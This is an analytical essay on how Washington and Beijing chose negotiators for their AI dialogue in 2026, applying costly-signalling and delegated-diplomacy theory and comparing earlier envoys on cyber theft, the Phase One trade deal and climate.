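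But this does not explain why Beijing preferred him to Ding. Reuters describes Ding, too, as a confidant of Xi, and Ding has higher rank and actual responsibility for AI. He Lifeng, unlike Ding, handles the trade negotiation and has a working relationship with Bessent. Protocol may also have counted against Ding, because a member of the Standing Committee would have been an unusually senior partner for a Treasury secretary. In either case Beijing was choosing someone to match Bessent, so the choice is weaker evidence of how China ranks AI than He Lifeng's position suggests.

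The other explanation is that Beijing wants to keep AI within its trade bargaining. The best evidence is the commerce ministry's own description of the New York talks. On 24 September its spokesperson said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", Global Times reported. This confirms that China counted those talks as a session on AI, but as part of the trade talks. The spokesperson also promised that follow-up would go through the same mechanism. In early September, Reuters had still expected talks "devoted exclusively to AI".

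The official summary of the New York meeting gives a similar impression. Xinhua describes the economic consultations and their guiding principles at some length, then ends with a single sentence on AI, which says the two teams "also held dialogues" on the subject but gives no topics or results. Some of this restraint was probably deliberate, since the presidents were to announce the dialogue a few days later and the negotiators would not have wanted to preempt them.

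After the summit, the foreign ministry presented the dialogue differently. On 28 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it an "intergovernmental dialogue" and did not mention trade consultations, according to Anadolu Agency. He instead linked it to China's wish for the United Nations to play a central part in governing AI. This could mean that the summit had taken AI out of the trade talks and that diplomats had regained some control over it.

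That would be reading a lot into one answer at a press conference. The foreign ministry takes questions on almost every subject that concerns another country, and Guo was replying to a foreign reporter. He also described the dialogue as part of a relationship of "strategic stability", but the Chinese summary of the November trade call ends with nearly the same words. The phrase is now standard in Chinese statements about the United States, so it does not show that AI has a status of its own.

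A trade channel suits some of Beijing's aims. Analysts told Chen that its priorities included the Mythos model, how Washington would control the release of future models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open models. The last is largely a question of market access, which He Lifeng and Li handle regularly. The other two need people who understand the models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, said in May that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Because He Lifeng is in charge of both AI and chip exports, Beijing can separate them on the agenda and still link them later.

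No public account shows He Lifeng offering cooperation on AI safety in return for chips, or threatening to withhold it over tariffs. The trade setting may not have been mainly China's idea, because the press identified Bessent as the American lead before Beijing had named anyone. If the source who spoke to Chen in May was right, China itself suggested a channel between finance officials, but it could have done so because it knew Bessent was the American lead.

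The evidence suggests that Beijing used its trade negotiators for the AI talks because they already had a working channel to Washington. This gave AI a powerful representative, but it also left the subject dependent on how the trade talks were going. A Chinese summary of a meeting on AI alone, or a named deputy from the science ministry or the Cyberspace Administration, would be a reason to think that Beijing had separated the AI dialogue from the trade talks. Neither had appeared by early December.

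## How the choice of a negotiator can reveal intent

Washington and Beijing both gave the AI talks to senior officials who were already running the trade talks. This choice is evidence of their intentions only if a government with no wish to cooperate would have chosen different people. Political scientists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in relation to threats of war, and their results apply to negotiators with some adjustment.

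Here, a "serious" government is one that intends to do what it agrees to, even when that becomes inconvenient. It may still want to win the AI race, distrust the other side and refuse most of its requests.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government can easily say it cares about AI risk whether or not it means it, and game theorists call such statements cheap talk. If saying so were enough to win concessions, every government would say it and nobody would learn anything from it. Cheap talk still works when both sides want the same thing, such as to have the right phone number for emergencies, but it fails when one side could gain by misleading the other.

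James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning a war, and in his model leaders can bluff.

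The basic condition is simple. Suppose that winning the other side's trust is worth B to a government. An act separates serious governments from unserious ones when

cost to a serious government ≤ B < cost to an unserious government.

An act can reveal intent when a serious government would gain by it, or at least lose nothing, while an unserious one would give up more than it gained. If both would give up less than the gain, B, both will act and an observer learns nothing. If both would give up more than B, neither will act. So the difference between what they would give up matters more than the total. A lavish signing ceremony proves little because both kinds of government give up about the same to hold one.

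Appointing specialist negotiators costs a serious government less because it has a use for them. Suppose, for illustration, that the trust gained by opening an office of AI specialists is worth 10 units and the office costs 15. A government that means to run an incident channel needs such specialists anyway and gets 8 units of useful work from them, so its net cost is 7. A government with no such plan gets no useful work from them, so its net cost is the full 15. Since the trust is worth 10, only the first government will open the office.

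*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's list. Installment costs fall due later whatever the other side does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs fall due at the start, but a government can recover them by doing what it promised. A permanent AI office involves both, since the salaries continue for years and the government recovers its early spending on training only if the work goes ahead. In Quek's experiments, most signals made a commitment more believable only when the cost was high, but reducible costs helped even when they were low.

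Quek also notes that a government may stop incurring installment costs. It could take credit for announcing an office, then close the office a year later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes institutions that commit a state to a course of action from those that serve as costly signals. An office that the next president can abolish is a weak commitment, but opening it may still be a reasonable signal of what the current president intends.

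### Bargaining through agents

Thomas Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, why it can help to have someone else bargain for you. An agent may have instructions he cannot change. American officials who negotiate under a law passed by Congress can refuse a concession more convincingly than officials who are free to grant it, provided the other side can see that Congress will not change the law in time. An agent may also have his own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

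Limited authority is therefore not always a sign of neglect. If He Lifeng asks Bessent to relax the chip rules, Bessent may find it convenient that he has no authority to write them. But the same limit makes his promises less believable. The agents Schelling describes are good at refusing requests, but an incident channel needs people who can convince the other side that their government will act.

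Schelling also considered cases where the same people negotiate about several subjects. Suppose two projects each cost 3 units, and each is worth 2 to country A and 4 to country B. A will not pay for either, so B pays for both. But if B can link the projects by credibly threatening to drop both unless A carries out one, A will agree, because it gets benefits of 4 for a cost of 3. B's costs fall by half. Linking subjects can therefore produce a fairer deal, but it relies on a threat, and a negotiator whose instructions cover only one subject is harder to threaten this way.

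Trade negotiators who take on AI also have a reason to be stubborn. If they will soon face the same person over tariffs, conceding on AI may make them look weak. A specialist who negotiates only on AI would worry less about this.

### An envoy who leans towards the other side

Leaders can phone each other, but they still send envoys. *Delegated Diplomacy* (Lindsey 2023) argues that they do so because the main difficulty in diplomacy is credibility, not communication. A foreign government will sometimes believe an envoy when it would not believe the envoy's leader.

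Kydd (2003) makes a related argument about mediators. A mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a reason to tell each side that the other is ready to fight, even if it isn't, so neither side believes him. A mediator who favours one side is more convincing when he tells that side to give way.

Lindsey (2016) applies this idea to envoys in "Diplomacy Through Agents", a chapter of *Essays on Information and Conflict*. His model is a game between a leader, the leader's diplomat and a foreign government.

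1. The leader chooses a diplomat who has a known bias, β, towards the foreign country.
2. The foreign government has a policy that benefits it by f and affects the leader by x, which is negative if the policy harms him. The leader and the diplomat know x, but the foreign government does not.
3. The diplomat tells the foreign government that he supports or opposes the policy. The message costs nothing.
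4. The foreign government keeps the policy or gives it up.
5. If the foreign government keeps the policy, the leader either puts up with it or forces a change, for example through sanctions or war. Forcing a change costs the leader c and also hurts the foreign government.

The leader uses force only if the policy harms him by more than c. The diplomat values the policy at x + β, so he objects only if the harm to the leader is greater than β. A more sympathetic diplomat objects less often, but when he does, the leader is more likely to be ready to use force. The foreign government knows this. When the diplomat objects, the probability that the leader is ready to use force is F(−c) / F(−β), where F(z) is the probability that x is below z. This probability rises with β and reaches 1 when β equals c.

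A diplomat with a bias of c is completely believable, because he objects only when his leader would use force. But he never helps the leader get rid of harmful policies that the leader wouldn't use force to stop. A diplomat with no bias objects to every harmful policy, so the foreign government often ignores him. Lindsey proves that the best bias for the leader is always above zero and below c.

His numerical example shows how large the effect can be. He sets c at 1 and assumes that the leader would be willing to use force in half of all cases. If the diplomat has no bias, the foreign government voluntarily gives up its policy in about 1 percent of cases, and nearly half end in conflict. At a bias of 0.49, it gives up its policy in about 69 percent of cases, and only 0.5 percent end in conflict. The best bias for the leader is about 0.51. At a bias of 1, no cases end in conflict, but the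 foreign government gives up its policy in only 50 percent of them.

An adviser who tells a leader what a foreign government will do should favour the leader's own side, which is the opposite of the bias that suits an envoy, so Lindsey suggests keeping diplomacy separate from intelligence work. He also finds that punishing an envoy who sympathises with the other side for staying silent does not help, because the envoy then objects more often and the other side believes him less.

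Lindsey tests the argument on the historical case of Walter Hines Page, the strongly pro-British American ambassador in London from 1913 to 1918. In five of eight disputes, Page supported President Woodrow Wilson's position and Britain made concessions. In the other three, Page made clear that he disagreed with Wilson, and Britain held firm. During one dispute over wartime shipping, Washington asked Page to present an American proposal as his own idea, evidently thinking it would carry more weight that way, but Page refused.

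That request is better evidence than the count of disputes, because Page may have supported Wilson mainly when American interests were so obviously at stake that Britain would have given way to anyone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* connects Lindsey's theory with "localitis", the tendency of diplomats to adopt their host country's view. Most governments treat this as a fault, but in Lindsey's model a moderate amount is useful.

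Lindsey's model only partly applies to AI talks. In the model, a leader benefits from a sympathetic envoy because the envoy wins him concessions, so appointing one does not prove goodwill. The AI talks also depend more on reassurance than on threats. If an American AI system broke into Chinese networks, Beijing would want to know whether it was an accident. By Kydd's reasoning, an envoy who mainly wanted to save the dialogue would always say it was, so Beijing would have little reason to believe him. It would have more reason to believe someone who cared enough about China's security to admit a deliberate attack, but few governments would knowingly appoint such a person.

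### When the envoy changes

Lindsey focuses on what an envoy wants, whereas Matt Malis's *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (2021) focuses on how much influence the envoy has at home. Ambassadors usually care more about good relations with their host country than anyone in Washington does. When an American ambassador leaves, an acting official takes over with the same legal powers but less influence over other departments and the White House. Foreign governments therefore have less reason to trust that official's promises. Malis expected more conflict and less trade while an acting official is in charge.

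A simple comparison could mislead because a government might withdraw its ambassador when it already expects trouble. Malis avoids this problem by using the State Department's practice of rotating ambassadors about every three years. An ambassador's arrival makes a handover three years later more likely, for reasons that have little to do with politics at that time. He used this pattern to estimate the effect of handovers in countries around the world from 1960 to 2014, although his conflict data end in 2010.

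A handover raised the chance of a new military dispute with the United States by 2.2 percentage points and cut American exports to the country by about 10 percent. These disputes include threats, displays and uses of force. The effect on disputes is large, since they began in only about 1 percent of the years without a handover, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a very small effect. A simpler calculation that does not use the three-year cycle gives a 0.9 percentage point rise in the chance of a dispute and a 2.3 percent fall in exports.

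Ambassadors differ from negotiators who fly in for two days, and Malis finds that the effects come mainly from turnover among career ambassadors, not political appointees. But his explanation applies to any official whose authority is temporary, including the acting special envoy who co-chaired the Geneva round for the United States.

Malis and Thrall (2025) find that larger embassies sign more agreements. Having one standard deviation more officers is associated with a signing rate roughly 18 percentage points higher. The average country signs about 0.52 agreements with the United States every half-year. The pattern is similar for attachés who specialise in one subject. Governments may post more staff where there is more to sign, so the figures do not prove that extra staff produce agreements, but they make it plausible that agreements depend on people whom the press never names.

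### Six features of a negotiator

Outsiders can judge a government's intent by looking at six features of its negotiator and the team behind him. Features that require the government to give up more can reveal more about its intent.

| Feature | What it costs a government | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | A few days of a senior official's time | The leader does not want to snub the other side |
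| Access to the leader | Some of the leader's attention | The negotiator can get decisions quickly |
| Authority over the agencies that must comply | A fight with the ministries that lose control | Promises will probably lead to action |
| Technical knowledge | Experts who are needed elsewhere | The government wants to settle details |
| Time free for the task | A capable official who does little else | Someone will notice if the work stops |
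| A staff that outlasts the meeting | Salaries and office space for years | The government expects to need the talks for a long time |

The press pays so much attention to a negotiator's rank because it is the easiest signal to see. But a government can send a senior official without being serious about AI, since a minister who is already flying to New York to discuss tariffs can add an hour on AI with little extra effort.

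A negotiator's access to the leader is harder to judge from outside. In Lindsey's model, the diplomat is useful only because he knows how much the leader really cares about an issue. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for almost 25 years, went back to Moscow as often as he could to keep up his contacts, and he remembered being left uninformed on only one important matter. Access alone is weak evidence of seriousness about AI, because a trusted adviser usually has it for other reasons, as Bessent and He both did before AI became part of their job.

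Authority over other agencies is probably the most revealing feature of a negotiator, and the rarest. Malis describes how Barbara Bodine, the American ambassador to Yemen, refused to let the FBI's chief investigator into the country after the bombing of an American warship in 2000. Her power over American officials there let her decide what her government did. A leader would have to overrule several ministers to give an AI negotiator similar power over the departments that control chips, model testing and the armed forces, and someone who wanted only good headlines would be unlikely to do that.

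Technical experts are scarce, so sending them is a sacrifice that can suggest a government wants to cooperate. But they can also learn about the other country's models, and a government with no interest in cooperation might send them for that reason. Their presence is stronger evidence of an intent to cooperate when they explain their own methods as well as ask questions.

A full-time official and a lasting staff create the installment costs that Quek describes. The government also gains employees whose careers depend on the subject and who will probably complain if their superiors forget it.

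### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 governments enter talks on AI risk and 30 of them are serious. Before seeing whom a government appoints, an observer should put the chance that it is serious at 30%.

Suppose 90 percent of the serious governments and 60 percent of the unserious ones choose a cabinet-level lead. Suppose also that 60 percent of the serious governments set up a standing technical office, but only 10 percent of the unserious ones do. The table shows the number of governments in each group.

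| What the observer sees | Serious governments | Unserious governments | Chance that the government is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet-level lead | 27 | 42 | 27/69 = 0.39 |
| No cabinet-level lead | 3 | 28 | 3/31 = 0.10 |
| Standing technical office | 18 | 7 | 18/25 = 0.72 |
| No standing technical office | 12 | 63 | 12/75 = 0.16 |

A cabinet-level lead raises the estimated probability that a government is serious only from 0.30 to 0.39. Nearly every serious government chooses one, but so do most unserious governments. Opening an office raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.72, even though four in ten serious governments never open one. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely serious governments are than unserious ones to make each choice, which is 1.5 times for the minister and 6 times for the office.

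The absence of a minister is more informative than the presence of one. In this example, the estimate drops to 0.10 for a government that does not send a minister, which is lower than for one without a technical office. If an observer sees a minister but no technical office, and the two choices are independent within each group, the estimate is 0.22, which is lower than it was before the observer saw either choice.

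That last figure depends on timing, because offices take months to set up. Suppose only 15 percent of serious governments and 2 percent of unserious ones would have opened an office within ten weeks. Finding no office at that point would lower the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.27. Finding none after two years would lower it much more.

The result also depends on how easily an unserious government can imitate the signal. If 30 percent of unserious governments opened an office, perhaps with only three borrowed staff, seeing one would raise the estimate only to 0.46. An observer should therefore ask how many people work there, what they know and who pays them.

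### Other reasons for the same choice

Apart from intent, the simplest explanation for a government's choice of negotiator is habit. Governments often give a new subject to whoever handled the last negotiation with the same country. If they do this whatever their intent, the choice shows only who was available. A departure from routine, such as moving an AI testing specialist into a team of trade officials, is more informative because someone had to decide on it and probably had to overcome objections.

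Rivalry between ministries can produce the same result. The minister who gets the job may have won an argument at home, or the other ministers may not have wanted it. In either case, the choice reveals little about what the leader intends. The rivalry can still affect results, because the ministries that lost may later refuse to help. An observer can look for a written order from the leader telling them to cooperate.

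Governments also match the rank of each other's negotiators, because sending someone junior to meet a minister looks like an insult. If 95 percent of both serious and unserious governments would match the other side, a match leaves the estimate in the example at 0.30. The first government's choice therefore reveals more than the second's. China's government probably chose second in 2026, but the second government can still choose freely who serves under its lead negotiator, where protocol matters less.

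The wish for publicity is harder to separate from seriousness, because publicity can put pressure on a leader to act. A president who announces a lead negotiator and a deadline may look foolish if nothing happens, but only if the promise was precise enough for people to see that he broke it. The promise of another "exchange" by November was too vague for that. Unannounced work is better evidence for the other government, which knows whether its experts' calls get answers, but the public usually cannot tell.

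Slow progress is also ambiguous, because a long delay can come from the arrangement between a government and its negotiator even when an agreement is possible. *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models a negotiator who knows more than his government about the drawbacks of an agreement and has different preferences. In some outcomes the parties agree at once, and in others they waste time before agreeing.

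### The busy minister and the full-time official

Suppose a minister would spend 24 days a year on AI, while a less senior official would spend more than 200. Appointing the minister attracts more attention but commits less of the government's working time to the talks. The minister can also drop the subject during a trade crisis, and few people will blame him.

Malis illustrates what a full-time mandate can do with John Wolf, who became ambassador to Malaysia in 1992 and found the embassy "basically on idle". Wolf dropped an old quarrel over a regional trade group, brought the Malaysian defence minister aboard an American aircraft carrier and advised a manufacturer on its bid to sell fighter jets to Malaysia. Within a year of starting this campaign, he had a signed deal worth $750 million. More senior officials in Washington could have done the same, but they had other countries to think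 about.

Wolf did find, however, that the title of ambassador gave him access to company heads and government officials he could not reach in his earlier posts. A junior official without this standing may have plenty of time but achieve nothing. Appointing a full-time envoy can also be a way for a leader to avoid dealing with a subject. Another ambassador quoted by Malis recalled that his last instruction before leaving for Bolivia was that senior officials hoped they would not have to pay the country much attention.

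A junior appointment means more than a senior one only if the official has a real mandate. He must be able to reach the leader and to get work out of other ministries without asking a minister to intervene each time. He also needs a task that others can check, such as drafting, by a fixed date, a procedure for reporting incidents. A government that only wanted to look busy might appoint a junior official, but it would probably not give him power over other ministries.

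## Earlier US-China envoys and what followed

Three earlier US-China negotiations give some idea of how much the choice of negotiator reveals. Xi sent the Communist Party's security chief to Washington over hacking in 2015, and his own economic adviser over tariffs from 2018. From 2021 each government had a full-time envoy for climate change. All four envoys had access to their leaders and helped produce an agreement, but the two governments kept some of these agreements much better than others.

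### Meng Jianzhu and the 2015 cyber agreement

By 2015 American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole trade secrets from American companies and passed them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American network security company FireEye, calls these the first American charges against foreign government personnel for commercial hacking. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and at the end of August newspapers reported that his staff were preparing to impose sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit in late September.

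Xi sent Meng Jianzhu ahead of him as his special envoy, and Meng was in Washington from 9 to 12 September, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015). Meng was a Politburo member and headed the Party's Commission for Political and Legal Affairs, China Daily (2015) reported. That commission supervises the police, the courts and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Meng therefore had authority over several of the agencies that would have to investigate or restrain hackers, but not over the PLA, whose officers were facing the American charges.

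The Americans also chose law enforcement officials for the talks. Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, hosted Meng and brought in the State, Treasury and Justice departments, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Meng also met the FBI director and Susan Rice, Obama's national security advisor. He left claiming an "important consensus", but analysts doubted that the visit would lead to major long-term progress, according to the South China Morning Post's *China seeks to ease Sino-US cyber tensions with top-level talks*.

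Obama and Xi announced an agreement on 25 September, less than two weeks after Meng left. The main terms, as given in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), were these:

- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to give companies a competitive advantage.
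- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, investigate attacks coming from its own territory and report what it found.
- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, starting before the end of 2015.
- A hotline would let officials escalate problems with such requests.

The pledge covered only theft meant to benefit companies, so ordinary espionage remained allowed. Obama called the pledge a "common understanding" and threatened sanctions on Chinese hackers who carried on (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015, *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*). Johnson and Attorney General Loretta Lynch were to chair the ministerial dialogue on the American side. Their *Joint Statement* presented the dialogue as a way to make sure that both countries kept their commitments.

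The Chinese list also named the agencies that would attend, unlike the September 2026 texts on AI.

Meng had helped create the dialogue, but Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led the Chinese side at its first meeting in Washington on 1 December 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. They also planned a joint exercise with invented incidents and agreed to settle the hotline's scope and procedures by the next meeting. Technical experts from both countries met two days later.

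For the second meeting, in Beijing in June 2016, the United States sent Suzanne Spaulding, an under secretary of homeland security. Johnson and Lynch stayed home after the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando. The two sides still agreed on a work plan for the hotline and decided to test it before September, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016). This suggests that sending a lower-ranking envoy did not mean Washington was losing interest.

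In August 2016, eleven months after the presidents had promised the hotline, China's police ministry reported that it was running, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. At their third meeting, in December, the ministers welcomed the launch, repeated the pledge against theft and recommended meeting once a year from then on, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016).

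The arrangement also continued for a time after Trump was first elected. In October 2017 his attorney general and acting homeland security secretary met Guo in a successor dialogue that covered drugs and immigration as well, and both sides reaffirmed the 2015 commitments, according to USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held*. There is no record of a second round.

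### How far the hacking fell, and why

FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found that they broke into victims' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 times in the United States. Break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013, but after the agreement it saw only 13 breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

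Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China seemed to be keeping its word. The timing makes this less clear, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and was steepest just before it. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* gives rough figures from the same company's data: more than 60 operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, and a fall from about two dozen to a handful after the agreement. By that count, about two-thirds of the reduction came before the presidents met.

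John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, credited American pressure for the fall in Chinese cyberattacks. He compared the charges, sanctions and diplomacy to "a giant 'No trespassing' sign", according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The timing partly supports him, since the fall began soon after the charges against the PLA officers and was steepest around the time of the sanctions threat.

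But Xi had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was reorganising the PLA, bringing its cyber units under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argued that American exposure of the hacking had helped him do this, which made the episode more cooperation than coercion. Some former officials told MIT Technology Review that commercial theft may never have been a priority for the central government. If so, Xi gave up little by promising to stop it.

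The Council on Foreign Relations credits both American pressure and Chinese reform. The most optimistic explanation in the Jamestown Foundation's *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace* is that the two together led the PLA to give up economic espionage. FireEye saw the agreement as one point in a longer series of changes, and suspected China might have arranged the last drop before Xi's visit to avoid bad publicity.

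Better concealment may also explain part of the fall. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly through its own customers. After a report exposed its tools in late 2014, one group replaced them with versions harder to detect. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused and still successful.

The agreement clearly did not start the decline in hacking, though it may have helped keep the numbers down afterwards. American pressure probably helped both to bring Meng to Washington and to reduce the hacking, so the reduction is weak evidence of what he achieved as envoy.

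The US trade representative's office reached a harsher conclusion in March 2018. It found that China was still conducting and supporting hacking of American companies, and cited this among its reasons for new tariffs. A month later CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly limited evidence of obvious violations. It pointed out that the pledge's wording made violations hard to prove, because an investigator has to show that the thieves meant to help a company. FireEye had run into the same problem with stolen navigation technology, which could be equally useful to an army or a manufacturer.

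In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers who had allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security. It accused them of breaking into firms that store data for other companies, with victims in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said this activity violated the 2015 commitment. The defendants were never tried, so no court has tested the charges.

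Meng's commission had overseen the accused ministry, which had sent officials to the dialogue. His authority over the ministry was probably a good sign that China could keep the promise, but it did not guarantee that China would continue to want to keep it.

### Liu He and the Phase One trade deal

Liu He was an economist who became a vice premier in March 2018, with a seat on the Politburo. He also ran the office of Xi's economic commission, the post He Lifeng now holds. He clearly had access to Xi. In 2013 Xi reportedly introduced Liu to Obama's national security advisor as someone very important to him.

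Liu came to Washington in May 2018 as Xi's special envoy, when the two countries were close to a tariff war. On 19 May the governments issued a joint statement in which China promised to buy significantly more American goods and services. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin announced the trade war was on hold. Ten days later the White House said it would go ahead with tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods.

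Xi sent Liu, a trusted envoy with a formal title, and Liu reached an agreement with Trump's Treasury secretary. The agreement collapsed because Trump did not support it. Liu's standing could not have shown that this would happen, because an envoy's standing can at best show what his own side is ready to do.

The talks resumed after Trump and Xi met in Buenos Aires in December 2018, and Liu was again Xi's special envoy when he visited in February 2019. According to Reuters, by May China had returned the draft agreement with changes to every chapter and had removed its promises to write the reforms into law. Trump announced higher tariffs. When Liu flew to Washington on 9 May, news reports noted that the Chinese announcement did not call him a special envoy.

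Many observers took this to mean that he had less power to make concessions. It could also have been a way to protect Xi, since a failed trip by a vice premier embarrasses the president less than a failed trip by his personal representative. Either way, the omission suggested low expectations in Beijing, which proved correct. Trump raised the tariffs on 10 May, while Liu was still in Washington, and the visit ended without a deal.

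The missing title was less useful for predicting the following months. Liu stayed in charge and signed the "Phase One" agreement with Trump at the White House on 15 January 2020. China's commerce ministry announced that trip without calling him an envoy, listing only his regular posts as a Politburo member, vice premier and head of the Chinese side of the economic dialogue. He had held the envoy's title in 2018, when he failed to save an agreement. The title seems to have been a better indication of how Beijing wanted a particular visit to look than of what Liu could do.

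Under the agreement, China was to raise its purchases of American goods and services above 2017 levels by a total of at least $200 billion over 2020 and 2021. It also promised stronger protection of intellectual property and better access for American farmers and financial firms. The United States cut one set of tariffs in half and kept most of the others.

The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, tracked the purchases month by month and found that China bought about 57 percent of the total it had promised, including the 2017 baseline, and none of the additional $200 billion. The results varied widely by category.

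| Category | Share of the two-year commitment that China bought |
|---|---|
| Farm products | 83 percent |
| Manufactured goods | 59 percent |
| Services | 52 percent |
| Energy | 37 percent |

The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, because it stopped Chinese tourists and students from travelling. Boeing also had few aircraft to deliver while its 737 MAX was grounded. But the targets had looked unrealistic before the pandemic, and Chad Bown, who ran the tracking, had doubted from the start that China could meet them. China did more to keep its promises to change rules, such as lifting limits on foreign ownership of financial firms.

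On paper, the agreement had a better enforcement system than anything in the AI dialogue. Officials were to meet regularly, and unresolved complaints would go up to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they failed to agree, the complaining side could impose tariffs. Neither the Trump nor the Biden administration used this system over the missed purchases in 2020. In October 2025 Jamieson Greer's office opened an investigation into whether China had complied. Greer had been chief of staff to Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative who negotiated the deal.

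Liu's closeness to Xi made it likely that China would eventually sign something, but it did not help predict that China would make only 57 percent of the purchases it promised. A vice premier can tell state companies to buy more soybeans, but he cannot create demand for aircraft during a pandemic. Liu may also have accepted targets that neither side expected China to meet.

### John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua

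Unlike Meng and Liu, who also had large departments or other policies to run, the two climate envoys worked almost entirely on climate diplomacy. Biden made John Kerry, a former secretary of state, his special presidential envoy for climate in January 2021 and gave him a seat on the National Security Council. China then brought Xie Zhenhua back as its special envoy for climate change. Xie was 71 and had led Chinese delegations at UN climate talks for about a decade. He had held ministerial rank but never sat on the Politburo, so he stood well below Meng and Liu in the Party.

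The two men had worked together on the agreements that led up to the 2015 Paris climate treaty. They met in Shanghai in April 2021 and issued a joint statement committing their countries to cooperate on climate change. By Xie's count, they then held about thirty meetings, mostly by video, before the UN conference in Glasgow that November. There they surprised other delegations with a joint declaration. It promised a working group to speed up action in the 2020s, and China said it would prepare a national plan to control methane, a powerful greenhouse gas.

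Neither envoy controlled the policies that mattered most. A separate White House office handled domestic American climate policy, and Congress decided the funding. In China, the planning and energy agencies approved coal power plants, while Xie worked from the environment ministry. Kerry repeatedly asked China to stop building these plants, but provincial governments kept approving large numbers of them through 2022 and 2023.

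Kerry and Xie's friendship was most useful when official contact broke down. Beijing suspended the climate talks in August 2022 over Taiwan, but the two envoys stayed in touch informally and spoke at that year's UN conference in Egypt. They could not restart the formal talks themselves, which resumed only after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November and agreed to it.

Kerry spent three days in Beijing in July 2023, much of it with Xie, and came home without an agreement. That same week, Xi told a conference that China would decide for itself how and how fast to cut emissions. In November the envoys met again at Sunnylands, an estate in California, and reached an agreement. Their governments published it as the Sunnylands statement the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The two countries started the working group they had promised two years earlier and backed a global effort to triple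 renewable energy by 2030. They also agreed that their next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, not only carbon dioxide.

Kerry and Xie were the envoys and were friends at both meetings, so their relationship does not explain why the one in July failed and the one in November succeeded. The difference in November was that the presidents were about to meet and needed results to announce. Kerry and Xie could probably draft the text faster because they knew each other so well.

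China kept some of these promises, though slowly. It published its methane plan in November 2023, two years after Glasgow, without a national target for cutting emissions. Its next climate target, which Xi announced in September 2025, covered all greenhouse gases. The United States under Biden set the same kind of target in December 2024, but Trump began to withdraw from the Paris treaty on his first day back in office.

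Xie and Kerry both left their posts in early 2024. Their successors, Liu Zhenmin and John Podesta, met in Washington in May and in Beijing in September, so the work did not depend wholly on the original pair. Full-time envoys and a working group had kept the climate talks going through a suspension and this change of personnel. The talks ended after the election of a president who rejected their purpose, and the Geneva channel on AI ended with the same change of president.

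### Rank, title and access as predictors

| | Cyber theft | Trade | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese envoy | Politburo member who supervised police and civilian intelligence | Politburo member and vice premier | Former minister-level official, full time |
| Title of special envoy | Yes | On some trips | Yes |
| Agreement | Within two weeks of his visit | 20 months after his first visit as envoy | Statements in April 2021, November 2021 and November 2023 |
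| Follow-up | Three ministerial meetings and a working hotline | Regular reviews and a complaints procedure | A working group, two years late |
| Main promise | Hacking fell, mostly before the agreement; US officials later alleged violations | China bought about 57 percent of the target | China published a methane plan without a national reduction target |

An agreement evidently did not require high Party rank, since Xie had the lowest standing of the Chinese envoys and produced the most joint texts. Rank may still have sped up the talks, because Meng could speak for several security agencies at once, while Xie could not have spoken for China's energy planners.

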